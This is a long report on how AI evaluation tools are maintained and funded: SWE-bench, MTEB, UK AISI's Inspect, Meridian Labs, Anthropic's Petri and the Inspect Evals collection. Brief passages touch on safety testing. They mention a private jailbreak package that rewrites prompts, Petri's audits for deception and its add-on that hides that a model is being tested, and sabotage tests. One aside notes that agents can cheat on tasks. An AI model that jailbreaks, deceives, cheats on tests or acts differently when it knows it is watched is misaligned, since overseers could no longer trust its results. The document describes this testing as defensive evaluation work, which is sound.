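SWE-bench describes the group behind the benchmark as researchers at Stanford and Princeton. The group has released something new at least every six months or so.

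| Date | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | SWE-bench Lite | 300 tasks, for cheaper testing |
| June 2024 | Docker version | A ready-made environment for the tests |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks selected by people, with OpenAI |
| October 2024 | SWE-bench Multimodal | Problems described partly in images |
| May 2025 | SWE-smith | Material for training programming agents |
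| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | A very small agent for running models |
| November 2025 | CodeClash | A test of working towards goals instead of set tasks |
| May 2026 | ProgramBench | A test of writing whole programs from scratch |

This way of working makes up for the weak rewards for maintenance, because a new test or agent can become a new paper. The group also measures its own agents on SWE-bench, so its members have the same reason to keep the benchmark working that EleutherAI had with lm-eval.

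The Docker version probably prevented a good deal of later repair work. Testing a fix for an old Django bug requires the Django code from that time and the packages it relied on. A Docker container stores both, so a new release of a package cannot break the test. However, the download is large, and users need some extra software on their machines.

John Yang, one of the original paper's two lead authors, seems to have stayed with the project. Yang's account was still active in SWE-bench's Hugging Face organisation in mid-2026, though only to list a paper. How the group divides the upkeep is unclear. SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark can outlast its founders, and better evidence that one can last when a founder keeps working on the same subject.

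It is also unclear whether SWE-bench was widely used before it received funding. OpenAI worked with the group on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, probably after the test had become popular, since a company would be unlikely to put effort into cleaning up a test that few people used. SWE-bench also thanks Open Philanthropy, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the computing company Modal, Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic, but gives no dates for their support.

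The SWE-bench researchers had universities behind them from the start, but so did the team that built jiant. The New York University lab stopped maintaining jiant after a change of method made it less useful. Interest in programming agents, by contrast, grew, and the SWE-bench group could keep extending its first idea. A good choice of subject may explain SWE-bench's survival as much as its host does.

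The group pays less attention to its older tests as it moves to newer work. Willison noted in February 2026 that it seldom updated the official rankings, though it had just run the current generation of models. The new run was valuable because AI companies usually report their own SWE-bench scores. The group tested every model with mini-SWE-agent, so differences in scaffolding did not affect the comparison.

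Users can run most of SWE-bench on their own machines, but they can score models on the Multimodal version only through sb-cli, the group's online tool. If the group closed that service, nobody outside the group could score a new model on those tasks. As at Arena, some of the support comes from companies with models in the rankings, in this case OpenAI and Anthropic.

### MTEB spreads the work

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search software uses these lists to find relevant documents. MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), which appeared in 2022, tests embedding models on tasks such as finding documents and sorting texts into groups.

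Four people wrote the original MTEB paper. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), by Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, describes the benchmark's upkeep and has five authors, none of whom wrote the original paper. The five list affiliations with the software companies Zendesk and Esker and with universities in France, Denmark and Russia. More than 170 people have contributed to the project.

Some of MTEB's maintainers had already extended it when they took on the role. Kenneth Enevoldsen and Márton Kardos had worked on a Scandinavian version, and Imene Kerboua on a French one. Niklas Muennighoff, first author of the original paper, co-wrote the Scandinavian study and a later expansion to more than 250 languages, so the old and new teams overlapped. Here too, adoption came first. Researchers elsewhere found MTEB useful enough to adapt, and some of them then helped maintain the shared version, whereas BigScience's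 researchers had kept their version of lm-eval separate.

With so many contributors, the maintainers cannot rely on everyone knowing what has changed. They run automatic checks on the code and the datasets, and they track versions of four things:

- the task, meaning the procedure for running and scoring a test
- the dataset
- the model
- the MTEB package itself

Suppose a volunteer finds duplicate questions in a dataset and removes them. The corrected dataset gets a new version number, and each saved result is labeled with the version it used, so people can tell whether two scores came from the same questions. This lets maintainers correct a test without quietly changing the meaning of old scores, though it would not have settled who had the authority to correct MMLU's wrong answers. Somebody still has to rerun the old models to compare them with new ones.

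Some tests also involve chance. For example, a program that sorts texts into groups may start from random positions and produce slightly different groups each time. The maintainers fix the random starting values so that a second run gives the same answer.

They also changed how scores reach the rankings. Model developers used to publish their own results on Hugging Face, and MTEB collected them. Developers now have to supply code that runs the model, and other people can question a result before the maintainers accept it. This exposed many small differences between models. Some models need the word "query:" before a search and "passage:" before a document, and they score too low if a harness leaves these out. The BGE family of models scored well below its published results until MTEB supported such prefixes. For models behind a company's API, the maintainers still have to trust that the company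 has not changed the model since the test.

A harder problem was that developers trained models on material very similar to the tests. The maintainers introduced a "zero-shot score", which shows how much of the benchmark is new to a model:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on ÷ all benchmark datasets)

If a benchmark has 40 datasets and a developer used the training portions of two, the score is 1 − 2/40, or 95%. At first the rankings showed only models that scored 100% or whose training data was unknown, so a model disappeared from the table if its developer admitted to using even one dataset. Users complained that this punished honesty, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a more detailed display. The score is still crude because it counts every dataset equally and depends on what developers disclose.

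MTEB's shared maintenance has had problems. While reorganising much of the code to support many more languages, the maintainers sometimes introduced incompatible changes in releases that users expected to contain only small improvements or fixes. These changes often broke the programs of developers who ran MTEB, and they complained. The maintainers have since paid more attention to compatibility with older versions. The documentation also fell behind the code as the project grew, and in 2025 the maintainers planned to generate more of it automatically.

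Chung and colleagues thank reviewers and contributors but no funder. Their employers may give them time to work on MTEB, or they may do it in their spare time. Because its maintainers work at several organisations, MTEB depends less on any one employer than HELM did on Stanford, but none of those employers has publicly promised to keep it running.

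## 2024 to 2026: Inspect, between a government institute and a nonprofit

MTEB depends on maintainers whose employers have made no commitment to support it. Inspect started with a far richer host, the UK AI Security Institute, which also needed a harness for its own daily work. The institute is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Yet by 2026 the engineer who had led Inspect had founded a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, and the institute was sharing Inspect's development with it.

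### Why a government institute built a harness

According to Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, the repository dates from 14 November 2023, less than two weeks after the government formally launched the institute. The institute's job was to find out whether new models could do serious harm. In *Case study* (2024), J.J. Allaire, who led the development of Inspect, lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and models that act on their own among the institute's concerns.

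A multiple-choice test can measure what a model knows about breaking into computers, but testing whether it can break into one requires giving it a computer and letting it try. lm-eval and HELM were built around questions with known answers, so the institute would have had to rebuild much of either one to run such tests.

The institute released Inspect publicly in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and republish the code. Allaire's main argument for this was that it would build trust, because outside researchers could check the government's methods. Allaire also wanted governments, companies and researchers to work on the same technical foundation. The release probably had a practical benefit too, because the institute tests other organisations' models, and a company can examine a worrying result more easily if it can run the same test.

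### How Inspect works

An Inspect test has three main parts. The dataset holds samples, each with an input for the model and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. The scorer compares that answer with the target.

Most of Inspect's flexibility comes from the solver, which can be anything from a single question to an agent that uses tools over many turns. In one example from the official guide, UK AISI's *Inspect*, the model can request a hint instead of answering. A few lines of code detect the request, add the hint to the conversation and prompt the model again.

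Users can also chain solvers. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) describes the institute's private package of jailbreaks, in which each jailbreak is a solver that rewrites the prompt. A researcher can put one in front of an existing security test without changing the test.

The short program below defines a test of an agent (the test is invented):

```python
@task
def find_password():
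    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("puzzles.json"),
        solver=react(tools=[bash()], attempts=2),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=40,
    )
```

Suppose the model has to find a password hidden on a computer, and the target is "heron42". Inspect starts a Docker container to serve as the computer. The built-in agent, `react`, gives the model the task and a tool for running commands. If the model issues a command to list files, Inspect runs it inside the container and returns the result for the model to use in its next step. This continues until the model submits an answer or the conversation reaches 40 messages. After a wrong answer, the model gets one more attempt. The scorer marks an answer right if it contains "heron42".

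The sandbox keeps any destructive command off the researcher's machine. Inspect can also require a person to approve a risky action before it runs.

Inspect can use a language model to grade answers that have no fixed wording, as AlpacaEval does. The grader is the model being tested unless the user chooses another, so readers may want to check which model did the grading before trusting a published score.

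Inspect's log records the prompts, outputs, scores, settings, tokens used and any errors. For an agent, it includes the full sequence of messages and commands, so a researcher can see whether the model failed at the task or the sandbox broke. Long runs often hit network errors or a provider's limits on requests. Inspect can retry the failed samples without rerunning the finished ones, which saves money when each sample is expensive.

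An Inspect test is a program, whereas a simple lm-eval test has been a configuration file since the December 2023 rewrite. Programs are harder to write and review, but they can describe an agent's behaviour much more freely.

### Extensions instead of a bigger core

Testing agents also requires connecting to many more outside systems. The guide lists support for over 20 model providers and at least five sandbox systems, including Docker and Kubernetes. If the core team wrote and repaired every connection, its workload would grow with each new user's needs.

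Inspect therefore lets separate packages supply many of its sandboxes. The core specifies what any sandbox must do, such as run a command or read a file, and each package implements those operations for one system. A university with an unusual computing cluster could write its own sandbox package and publish it without anyone's permission. Its researchers would then change only the sandbox setting in their tests.

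Other packages use hooks, which are points in a run where Inspect calls outside code. MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments, has a package that uses hooks to copy events from each run to an MLflow server. *Extending Inspect Framework* describes a similar connection to Weights & Biases, a service for storing and comparing results online. The core team did not have to add either product to Inspect.

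In February 2026, UK AISI listed 20 extension packages in its public gallery.

| Maintainer named in the gallery | Packages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Meridian Labs | 7 | Scout, for analysing transcripts; Flow, for organising large runs |
| UK AISI | 6 | Sandboxes for Kubernetes and Amazon's cloud; tools for cyber tests |
| Seven others | 7 | Packages from Hugging Face, Anthropic, Arcadia Impact and the chip company Groq |

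The institute's six include the Inspect Evals collection, although a separate team at Arcadia Impact runs it, as Bailey, its head of technology, explains.

When an outside system changes, the people who wanted Inspect to connect to it have to repair the connection. In lm-eval, by contrast, the connections to two Neural Magic products were inside the harness, so EleutherAI was responsible for them until Baber Abbasi deleted them. But a change to Inspect's core could break many packages at once, including some that their developers no longer maintain.

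The core team also maintains some of the difficult integrations itself. One, the agent bridge, lets people test an agent they built with other software. It intercepts the agent's calls to OpenAI's Python library, sends them to whichever model is under test and records the exchange. This saves users from rewriting their agents, but Inspect's maintainers have to keep up with changes in a library they don't control.

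### Who did the work

Allaire had an unusual background for someone writing research code, having founded RStudio (now Posit), a company whose programming tools are popular with statisticians, and developed open-source software there since 2009. Most student-built repositories came from people who had never maintained a large public library. According to Husain, Allaire built Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, where Allaire's title was staff engineer.

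No per-person count of commits to Inspect turned up. The closest substitute is Ecosyste.ms's count of pull requests (proposed changes) from around the end of August 2025.

| Account or group | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allaire, two accounts | 655 | 41% |
| `dragonstyle` | 345 | 21% |
| `epatey` | 75 | 5% |
| Six accounts with government initials or "gov" in their names | 137 | 8% |
| An automated account | 33 | 2% |
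| More than 140 other accounts | 368 | 23% |
| Total | 1,613 | 100% |

The development distribution score, calculated from these figures instead of commits, is 1 − 655/1,613, or 0.59. Allaire has both a personal account and a work one, and a program that treated them as two people would get 1 − 475/1,613, or 0.71, which is almost the same as lm-eval's published score.

`dragonstyle` is probably Charles Teague, who had founded several companies and created the Quarto publishing system with Allaire. Exceeds AI, an automatic summary of programmers' work, credits a "Chris Teague" with much of Inspect's interface, including the parts that display long transcripts. On this evidence, Inspect had two leading developers and HELM had one, so losing either of Inspect's would have done less damage than losing HELM's. But given their history together, Teague and Allaire might also have left together.

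Six accounts have names containing "aisi", "gov" or the initials of a government department. Their owners presumably worked for the government, though one may be a shared account. The institute has not published how many people it paid to work on Inspect, or for how much of their time. The employer of `epatey`, the third most active contributor, is also unclear.

Inspect has no separate budget either. The institute's £66 million a year also has to cover its testing and research. Five engineers working full time on Inspect, at an assumed £150,000 each including overheads, would cost £750,000 a year, or about 1.1% of the total. The institute could easily afford that for as long as Inspect remained useful to it, but the overall budget doesn't show that anybody has set the money aside.

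At least one regular contributor relied on small grants. Duong reports in *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect* seven months of work and 56 accepted changes across Inspect's repositories, half of them to the core. The changes included a way to correct scores after a run and support for a Google model that operates a computer. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, provided $10,000 initially and another $10,000 one month later. Duong then worked unpaid for five months while looking for longer-term funding.

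Meridian later based two of its packages on Duong's work, one of them a sandbox. This is a good result for the extension system, which let an outsider build something useful without waiting for the core team. The funding is less encouraging. Duong had estimated that replacing an industry salary would take about $15,000 a month, so the two grants would have covered about six weeks.

### How large the project became

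Inspect had over 50 contributors in November 2024, according to UK AISI, and more than 240 by June 2026. UK AISI's *inspect_ai* repository then held 6,128 commits, or about 200 a month since its creation, compared with about 108 a month for HELM up to May 2025. Commits vary too much in size for a close comparison, but work on Inspect was clearly not slowing to a stop.

Releases came quickly too. By early September 2025 there had been 128 versions in 17 months, or between seven and eight a month.

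Inspect had 2,170 stars in June 2026, according to Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects. HELM had more the previous August, even though it was less active and about to end. Download counts, by contrast, make Inspect look more popular than it was. Ecosyste.ms reports more than 1.9 million downloads in a single month of 2025, but only 192 accounts had ever opened an issue, so automated systems must have made most of the downloads.

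The maintainers took nine days on average to close an issue and about a day to deal with a pull request. The second figure may be misleading because the core team wrote most of the pull requests, and developers can often accept a colleague's work with little discussion. Fast responses show that someone is paying attention now, but AlpacaEval's maintainers were just as fast in their first year, and its releases stopped soon afterward.

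### What Apollo Research wanted from a harness

Organisations whose main work is testing models have more reason than most users to care about a harness's future, because moving hundreds of tests to another one takes a lot of work. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had built its own framework and run tens of thousands of samples with it, but dropped it after trying Inspect for three months.

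Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives several reasons against switching to Inspect. Converting old tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo would lose control over design decisions and might have to wait longer for features. Its own framework also checked more strictly that each piece of code received the right kind of data, which Inspect's developers had given less priority.

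Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests when working with partners who used different software. It expected Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build, including secure sandboxes for agents. It also thought other organisations were likely to choose Inspect, which would make sharing easier still.

The maintainers' behaviour was a major factor in the decision. Apollo's staff often got good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and some features were ready the morning after they asked for them. They felt that the developers took their disagreements with the design seriously. By the end of the trial, Apollo expected the team to maintain Inspect "for at least a few years".

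That expectation rested more on trust in people than on a contract. Apollo mentions no written commitment from the institute, and it names Allaire as the leader of the team it trusted. It must also have known that the institute, a large organisation in the same field, used Inspect every day. Husain reports that by mid-2025 nearly all of the institute's automated evaluations ran on it. A host's own dependence on a harness may convince a cautious adopter more than a promise would, because the host would also suffer if the harness stopped working.

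METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, made a similar choice. On the page for its own tool, *Vivaria*, METR recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is winding down new features in Vivaria. It has since written *Hawk*, a platform for running Inspect on cloud servers, and has advertised for an engineer to manage both. METR also contributes code to Inspect.

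These decisions remove some of Inspect's competition and give it some protection if its present maintainers stop. METR now employs people who know the code well and have a strong reason to keep it working. They could repair METR's own copy, though maintaining a public version for everybody would be a much larger commitment.

Government use is harder to measure. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxes, but the institute doesn't name them. Manifund's *Inspect Evals* names the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a user of the Inspect Evals collection, which runs on Inspect. Husain also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the developers of Grok as Inspect users. None of these sources quantifies how much each organisation relies on Inspect.

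### Meridian Labs

For its first two years, Inspect appeared to the public as a government project. An older version of its documentation, also called UK AISI's *Inspect*, credits only the institute. By November 2026, the official guide credited both the institute and Meridian Labs, and the institute described Allaire as Inspect's creator and a founder at Meridian.

No public account explains when or why the arrangement changed. One guess is that Allaire wanted a permanent place to continue the work, since a sabbatical is temporary. Another is that a nonprofit suited the project better, because it can accept donations and adopt other organisations' tools more easily than a government department can.

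The two organisations have not divided the project cleanly.

| Part of the project | Where it is, or who has access |
|---|---|
| Inspect's code | A British government account on GitHub |
| Documentation | The institute's website |
| Recommended citation | The institute |
| Package that users install | Allaire's account, among others, can publish it |
| Scout's code | Meridian's own GitHub account |

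The GitHub account belongs to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government abolished nine months before the repository was created.

Control of the package could matter more if the institute stopped supporting Inspect. PyPI lists `inspect-ai` among Allaire's packages, alongside Scout, Flow and several other Meridian tools. The MIT licence would allow Meridian to copy the code to its own account, where Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents* already places Scout. Allaire could then publish new versions under the existing package name, and most users would receive them through the usual installation command. A group without access to that name would first have to persuade users to switch to a different package.

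The institute could also keep Inspect going without Meridian. It still runs evaluations on Inspect, employs engineers who have worked on it and controls the main repository. Inspect is therefore better protected against the loss of one host than HELM was. It is less clear how well Inspect would survive the loss of Allaire, who has led it throughout. His move to a new organisation left him in charge, so it was a much easier test than any of lm-eval's four handovers.

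### Petri moves to Meridian

In 2026 Meridian took on Petri, a tool Anthropic had released the previous October to look for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One model, the auditor, then acts it out with the model under test, and a second model, the judge, scores the transcript. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri used Inspect from the beginning and that Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models.

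Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian on 7 May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic donates Petri alignment audits to independent Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic says Petri should be independent of any AI company so that people will accept its results as neutral. Anthropic had used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rival might reasonably hesitate to trust a test that Anthropic controlled, even if the code was open.

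The transfer also gave Meridian more to maintain. Petri's third version, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can change either one. An add-on called Dish makes the test harder for a model to recognise, for example by using the instructions and software that surround the model in real use. Anthropic has connected Petri to Bloom, its tool for studying one behaviour in depth. Any of these additions can break when models or their providers' software change.

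The UK institute also has an interest in this work, because it made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. It now relies on Meridian for Petri and for some of Inspect's development. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any money or staff moving with Petri. HELM's history suggests this matters, since its engineer had to fit general repairs around a growing number of specialised projects.

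The announcement also lists Inspect as one of Meridian's tools, and the news site IT Brief New Zealand repeats this. Meridian does much of the development, but the institute still controls the repository and the website.

### Who pays now

Meridian, the institute and Anthropic have not disclosed Meridian's funders, budget or number of staff in anything they have published about these tools. This leaves the argument for moving Petri incomplete. A nonprofit is legally independent of AI companies, but if those companies supplied most of its income, they could still influence which tools it maintained.

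The record doesn't show who pays Inspect's maintainers either. Meridian may or may not pay Allaire a salary. The institute may have a contract with Meridian, as it had with Arcadia Impact for Inspect Evals, but neither has announced one. Some other regular contributors probably still work for the government, judging by their account names in 2025.

UK AISI mentions "long-term resourcing commitments" for the whole institute but does not give their length or amount. In its 2026 post, UK AISI promises to keep updating its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the computing and security systems around its evaluations. For Inspect, it says only that it hopes the framework will "continue to grow". It gives no minimum period of support, no budget and no plan in case either organisation withdraws.

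## 2024 to 2026: the Inspect Evals collection and its funding gap

The UK AI Security Institute has not published what it spends on Inspect, but more is known about the funding of Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests that runs on it. That funding fell short in autumn 2025, and the team maintaining the collection appealed to donors. In its appeal, the team explained how many people the work needed and what they cost. Nobody has published this information for lm-eval, HELM or Inspect.

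### A collection meant to end duplicated work

UK AISI announced Inspect Evals on 13 November 2024, according to its list of publications. Its partners were Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the collection began in May 2024 as a handful of examples for people learning to use Inspect.

Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own private versions of the same tests. They duplicated each other's work, nobody outside checked it, and they ran fewer tests than they wanted. Tests of agents were especially slow to set up, but with the collection a researcher could run one with a single command. More than a dozen users had contributed tests by the time of the announcement.

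The institute contracted Arcadia to manage the collection from January 2025. Arcadia's AI Safety Engineering Taskforce did the work. Justin Olive and Alexandra Abbas had launched the taskforce, and Celia Waggoner joined it as programme manager. By September 2025 the team had delivered work worth about £110,000. It could not give an exact figure because the first contract also covered a related project. Arcadia also paid some contractors from its own budget.

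The collection grew quickly, from over 70 tests in July 2025 to over 90 in September and over 120 by May 2026.

### What the upkeep consisted of

Volunteers working in five-week cohorts wrote many of the new tests. Abbas and colleagues credit the institute with funding development and maintenance, and the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy with funding the coordination of the volunteers.

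The collection still needed paid staff to review what volunteers wrote and maintain it after they left. In *Fit Testing AI Benchmarking*, Declan describes contributing a test partly to find out whether this kind of work would make a good career. Declan thought creating a test was probably one of the easier tasks and maintaining a framework might be more interesting. A volunteer who is trying out a career gains most from the first contribution and has less reason to come back and repair it.

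Each contribution had to include automatic tests of any special tools or scoring code, and a check that the program could still reach its dataset. A person also read the logs to confirm that a leading model, or a human, could complete the tasks. The model would look less capable than it was if a tool was broken, and more capable if it had found a way to cheat. When an agent failed every task, the contributor had to read its attempts to find out whether the test was hard or the sandbox was faulty. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* also lists, for reviewers, which files need matching changes in the documentation.

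Then came the comparison with published results, which had to agree within 5%. Contributors often ran only a sample of the questions to save money, and this makes the comparison less reliable than it sounds. Suppose a model's published score is 70% and the new version of the test is a perfect copy. On 100 questions, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. Chance alone would then put the result more than five points away from 70% about a quarter of the time, and somebody would have to look for a fault that did not exist. On 400 questions it would happen about 3% of the time. A faulty version can also pass by luck.

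Models may answer the same question differently on each attempt, so the team also had to decide how often to repeat a test. Abbas and colleagues used a rule from the statistician Evan Miller's work at Anthropic:

E[σᵢ²] ÷ K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here K is the number of attempts at each question, σᵢ² is how much the score on question i varies between attempts, and Var(x̄) is how much average scores vary between questions. If the average variation between attempts is 0.10 and the variation between questions is 0.14, a single attempt adds a lot of noise. With ten attempts, the left side falls to 0.01, and more attempts would make little difference. The team estimated these quantities by running 100 questions ten times each.

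Running the models still cost much less than paying people. At the usual limit of $100 per test, checking all 90 tests in the collection once would have cost at most $9,000.

### The shortfall of autumn 2025

By September 2025, users and contributors had complained that replies were too slow, so the team set targets. It aimed to give a first response to a proposed change within three days and answer each follow-up within 24 hours. It also aimed to respond to a bug report within three days, and usually to fix the bug in that time. It tried to keep some time free for urgent requests from prominent users, who sometimes needed help within about a day.

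The team calculated from its past work that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, with nothing left for urgent requests or growth. It expected to have less than 45 hours.

Arcadia did not say what period these hours covered, but the staff list in its appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, suggests they were weekly.

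| Person | Role | Planned hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Bailey | Technical lead | 40, from mid-October |
| Celia Waggoner | Programme and engineering manager | About 20 |
| Matt Fisher | Senior engineer | 20–30 |
| Scott Simmons | Engineer | 15–20 |
| Tania Sadhani | Engineer | 10–15 |
| Alexander Putilin | Engineer | 4–8 |

These add up to between 109 and 133 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs. The four people below the two leaders account for 49 to 73 of those hours, a range that includes the 68 the team needed.

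Only Bailey was to work full time. Simmons also had a job at a bank, Sadhani was studying for an honours degree, and Putilin was doing contract work for Anthropic. Arcadia could therefore buy engineering time in small amounts, but most of its engineers had to divide their attention.

Arcadia had asked the institute to fund an increase in Arcadia's capacity from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3.0, but it got 1.2. The institute's budget was tight, and 20% value added tax also had to come out of the new contract's total. The contract was to provide £53,000 for September to November.

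A bridge grant of $50,000, meant to cover the gap until the team found longer-term money, would bring the budget to £90,000. The grant was worth about £37,000, so the other £53,000 was probably what remained after tax. If so, the institute was paying about £63,600, including £10,600 in VAT. The VAT would have covered more than a quarter of the gap.

| | Contract alone | Contract and bridge grant |
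|---|---|---|
| Budget for three months | £53,000 | £90,000 |
| Staff | 1.2 FTE | About 3.0 FTE |
| Same budget for a year | £212,000 | £360,000 |
| Yearly cost of one FTE | £177,000 | £120,000 |

The full team would therefore have cost about £360,000 a year, or £4,000 for each of the 90 tests. These figures are rough. One FTE costs much less in the right-hand column, perhaps because the contract already covered managers and other costs that would not grow with the team. The budget also paid for adding and improving tests, so £4,000 overestimates the annual cost of just keeping a test running.

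Without the grant, Arcadia expected to have to cut either its engineers or its managers. It warned that cutting the engineers would essentially stop reviews and bug fixes. The warning is plausible, although Arcadia had a reason to emphasize the risk because it was asking for money. A team of 1.2 FTE has about 48 hours a week for all its work, including management.

The lack of staff was already causing another problem for users. In September, six people at the UK institute and two at its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sent the team detailed comments. Some did not trust the tests and ran their own checks before using them, which again duplicated effort.

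### Who filled the gap

Several donors together gave the full $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. Both were regrantors, people who distribute a budget from Manifund as they see fit. Hobbhahn wrote that the work deserved "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars" from a large funder. Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term.

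Hobbhahn's lower figure is about right, since £360,000 a year is about $490,000 at the exchange rate in Arcadia's budget. The grant paid for a tenth of that, and the team had to use part of its three months to look for the next funder.

The most obvious candidate to fund the collection was the UK institute, which was already its main user. Arcadia published all eight statements of support it received, and five came from institute staff. One supporter called the collection core to their research. Closing the gap for a full year would have cost about £148,000, or 0.2% of the institute's yearly £66 million. The institute as a whole could clearly afford that, but the contract came from one team, whose budget may have been much tighter.

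Money for new work was easier to find. Contracts Finder (2025), a government register, lists a £545,000 contract, running from December 2024 to September 2025, to design and build tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The institute spent about five times as much on these tests as on Arcadia's work up to September 2025. Find a Tender, another register, describes a contract worth £5 million before VAT to support the institute's research and evaluations. These comparisons are imperfect, because the institute needs some tests that it can keep private, and the £5 million covers much more than test code.

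Arcadia also had large grants for other purposes. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* records £1,256,600 for an office, effective altruism groups and AI safety community projects. The same amount would have paid for Inspect Evals at the full level for about three and a half years. A grant for an office can't normally be spent on software, so a well-funded host may still be unable to pay for maintenance.

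Some of the labour was unpaid. Anthony Duong, the Inspect contributor who went unpaid for five months, also made 25 of the accepted changes to Inspect Evals. He had planned to stay for two months and worked on the collection's open issues when other work was held up. Hobbhahn had meant the second of Duong's two grants to cover one month, until other funding was confirmed. That funding was not confirmed, and Duong asked for a third grant.

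Duong was an experienced, unpaid volunteer, but Arcadia's paid staff still had to review the changes Duong made. According to Duong, they looked at five of the first six within three working days and tested the changes themselves.

### The move to Generality Labs

The arrangement was changing again in early 2026. Jay Bailey wrote that Arcadia still maintained the collection under contract to the institute, but that a restructuring was under way with an uncertain outcome. Bailey did not know whether the team was hiring.

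By September 2026 the collection's maintainer was Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI. The collection's guidance from around May already recommends Generality Labs' template for writing new tests, so the nonprofit was involved by spring. It may have come out of Arcadia's restructuring, though no public account explains when the work moved or whether the same people still do it.

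The collection's code is still in a British government account on GitHub, and the package index still lists the institute as the author. Generality Labs, however, credits the institute, Arcadia and the Vector Institute only with helping to found the collection, and names no current funder. The institute may still be funding it, or donors may have taken over, as Hobbhahn and Nanda hoped.

Work on the collection has continued, whoever is paying for it. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out on 25 September and version 0.30.0 on 23 November, which is about one release a week if the maintainers skipped no numbers. Between those releases, they made the collection usable with Python 3.14, except for one test.

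Staff had also dealt with the `datasets` 4.0.0 breakage by converting or replacing whatever relied on older releases of the library, which is work that volunteers often postpone. Both versions require `datasets` 4.8.5 or later, while HELM's last scheduled release, in April 2026, still required a version below 4.0.

### From a shared package to a register

On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests. Anyone who writes one now keeps it in their own repository and asks for a listing in the Inspect Evals Register, which points users to it.

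The maintainers explain that one package could no longer meet its users' conflicting needs. Researchers want a test to behave the same way for years, which is easiest if its software never changes. But in a shared package, freezing the libraries for one test can cause conflicts with another. In one small example, the test SciKnowEval relies on a library that the collection installs only with Python 3.12 or earlier.

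Quality control was the other difficulty. Users wanted reliable tests, which only thorough checking could provide. But checking every submission this way discouraged contributors and took more time as submissions increased.

The maintainers cite Helm (unrelated to Stanford's HELM), a tool for installing software on groups of computers. Helm's developers once kept everyone's installation recipes, called charts, in one repository. When the repository grew too large, they moved to a searchable index of charts that other people host.

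A researcher submitting an evaluation must have a public repository that uses Inspect and includes a file listing the other software it needs. The researcher fills in a short form with the repository's address, a description, any results and the identifier of one commit, so that later changes to the code will not affect users without warning.

A program checks that the repository and the commit exist and that the test's name is not taken. Claude, Anthropic's model, then reviews the code to check that the test has a dataset and a scorer, that the description is accurate, and that the code will not steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. If Claude flags a problem, Maya can change her code or appeal to a maintainer. Once a maintainer accepts the listing, a page with instructions appears in the collection's documentation. A user copies Maya's repository at the chosen commit, installs its dependencies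 and runs the test.

These checks are much lighter than the old ones, and nobody has to show that the scores match published results. Inspect Evals still has standards for validity and scoring, but a test no longer has to meet them to be listed. The maintainers plan to show how well each test meets those standards and let users decide how much that matters to them.

### Only approved contributors

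When the register opened, Inspect Evals still welcomed outsiders' bug fixes to the tests already in the package. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* promised a review within a couple of days, with a language model giving the first comments. By 25 September the maintainers accepted changes only from people they had approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault by describing it and uploading the logs that show it.

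The maintainers do not explain the new rule, but coding agents are a likely reason. An agent can write a plausible fix in minutes, and a person then has to check whether it is correct. The earlier guide encouraged contributors to use agents but required them to test the code themselves and write their own replies to reviewers. It added that the maintainers "do not wish to converse with an AI" that isn't labelled as one. A good log may now be more useful to the maintainers than an outside contributor's fix, since their own agent can write one.

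Under the rule, outsiders can still earn approval, but they have fewer chances to show the maintainers what they can do. This could make new maintainers harder to find, though the effect may take years to appear. Matt Fisher joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and was the team's main senior engineer from January 2025. lm-eval also found its later maintainers among people who were already contributing.

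### What the maintained tests leave unrecorded

The maintainers still look after the tests already in the package. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examined all 124 tests that met its criteria in one fixed version of the collection. For 110 of them, no one could recalculate a previously published result from the evidence that had been kept.

Most of the 110 tests could probably be run again, but a new run produces new answers, which cannot show how somebody obtained the old score. In 47 cases the researchers could not tie the surviving evidence to the published result. Another 35 had no records for comparing models, and nine were missing a judging model's decisions. The other 19 stopped for various reasons or belonged to a separate random sample.

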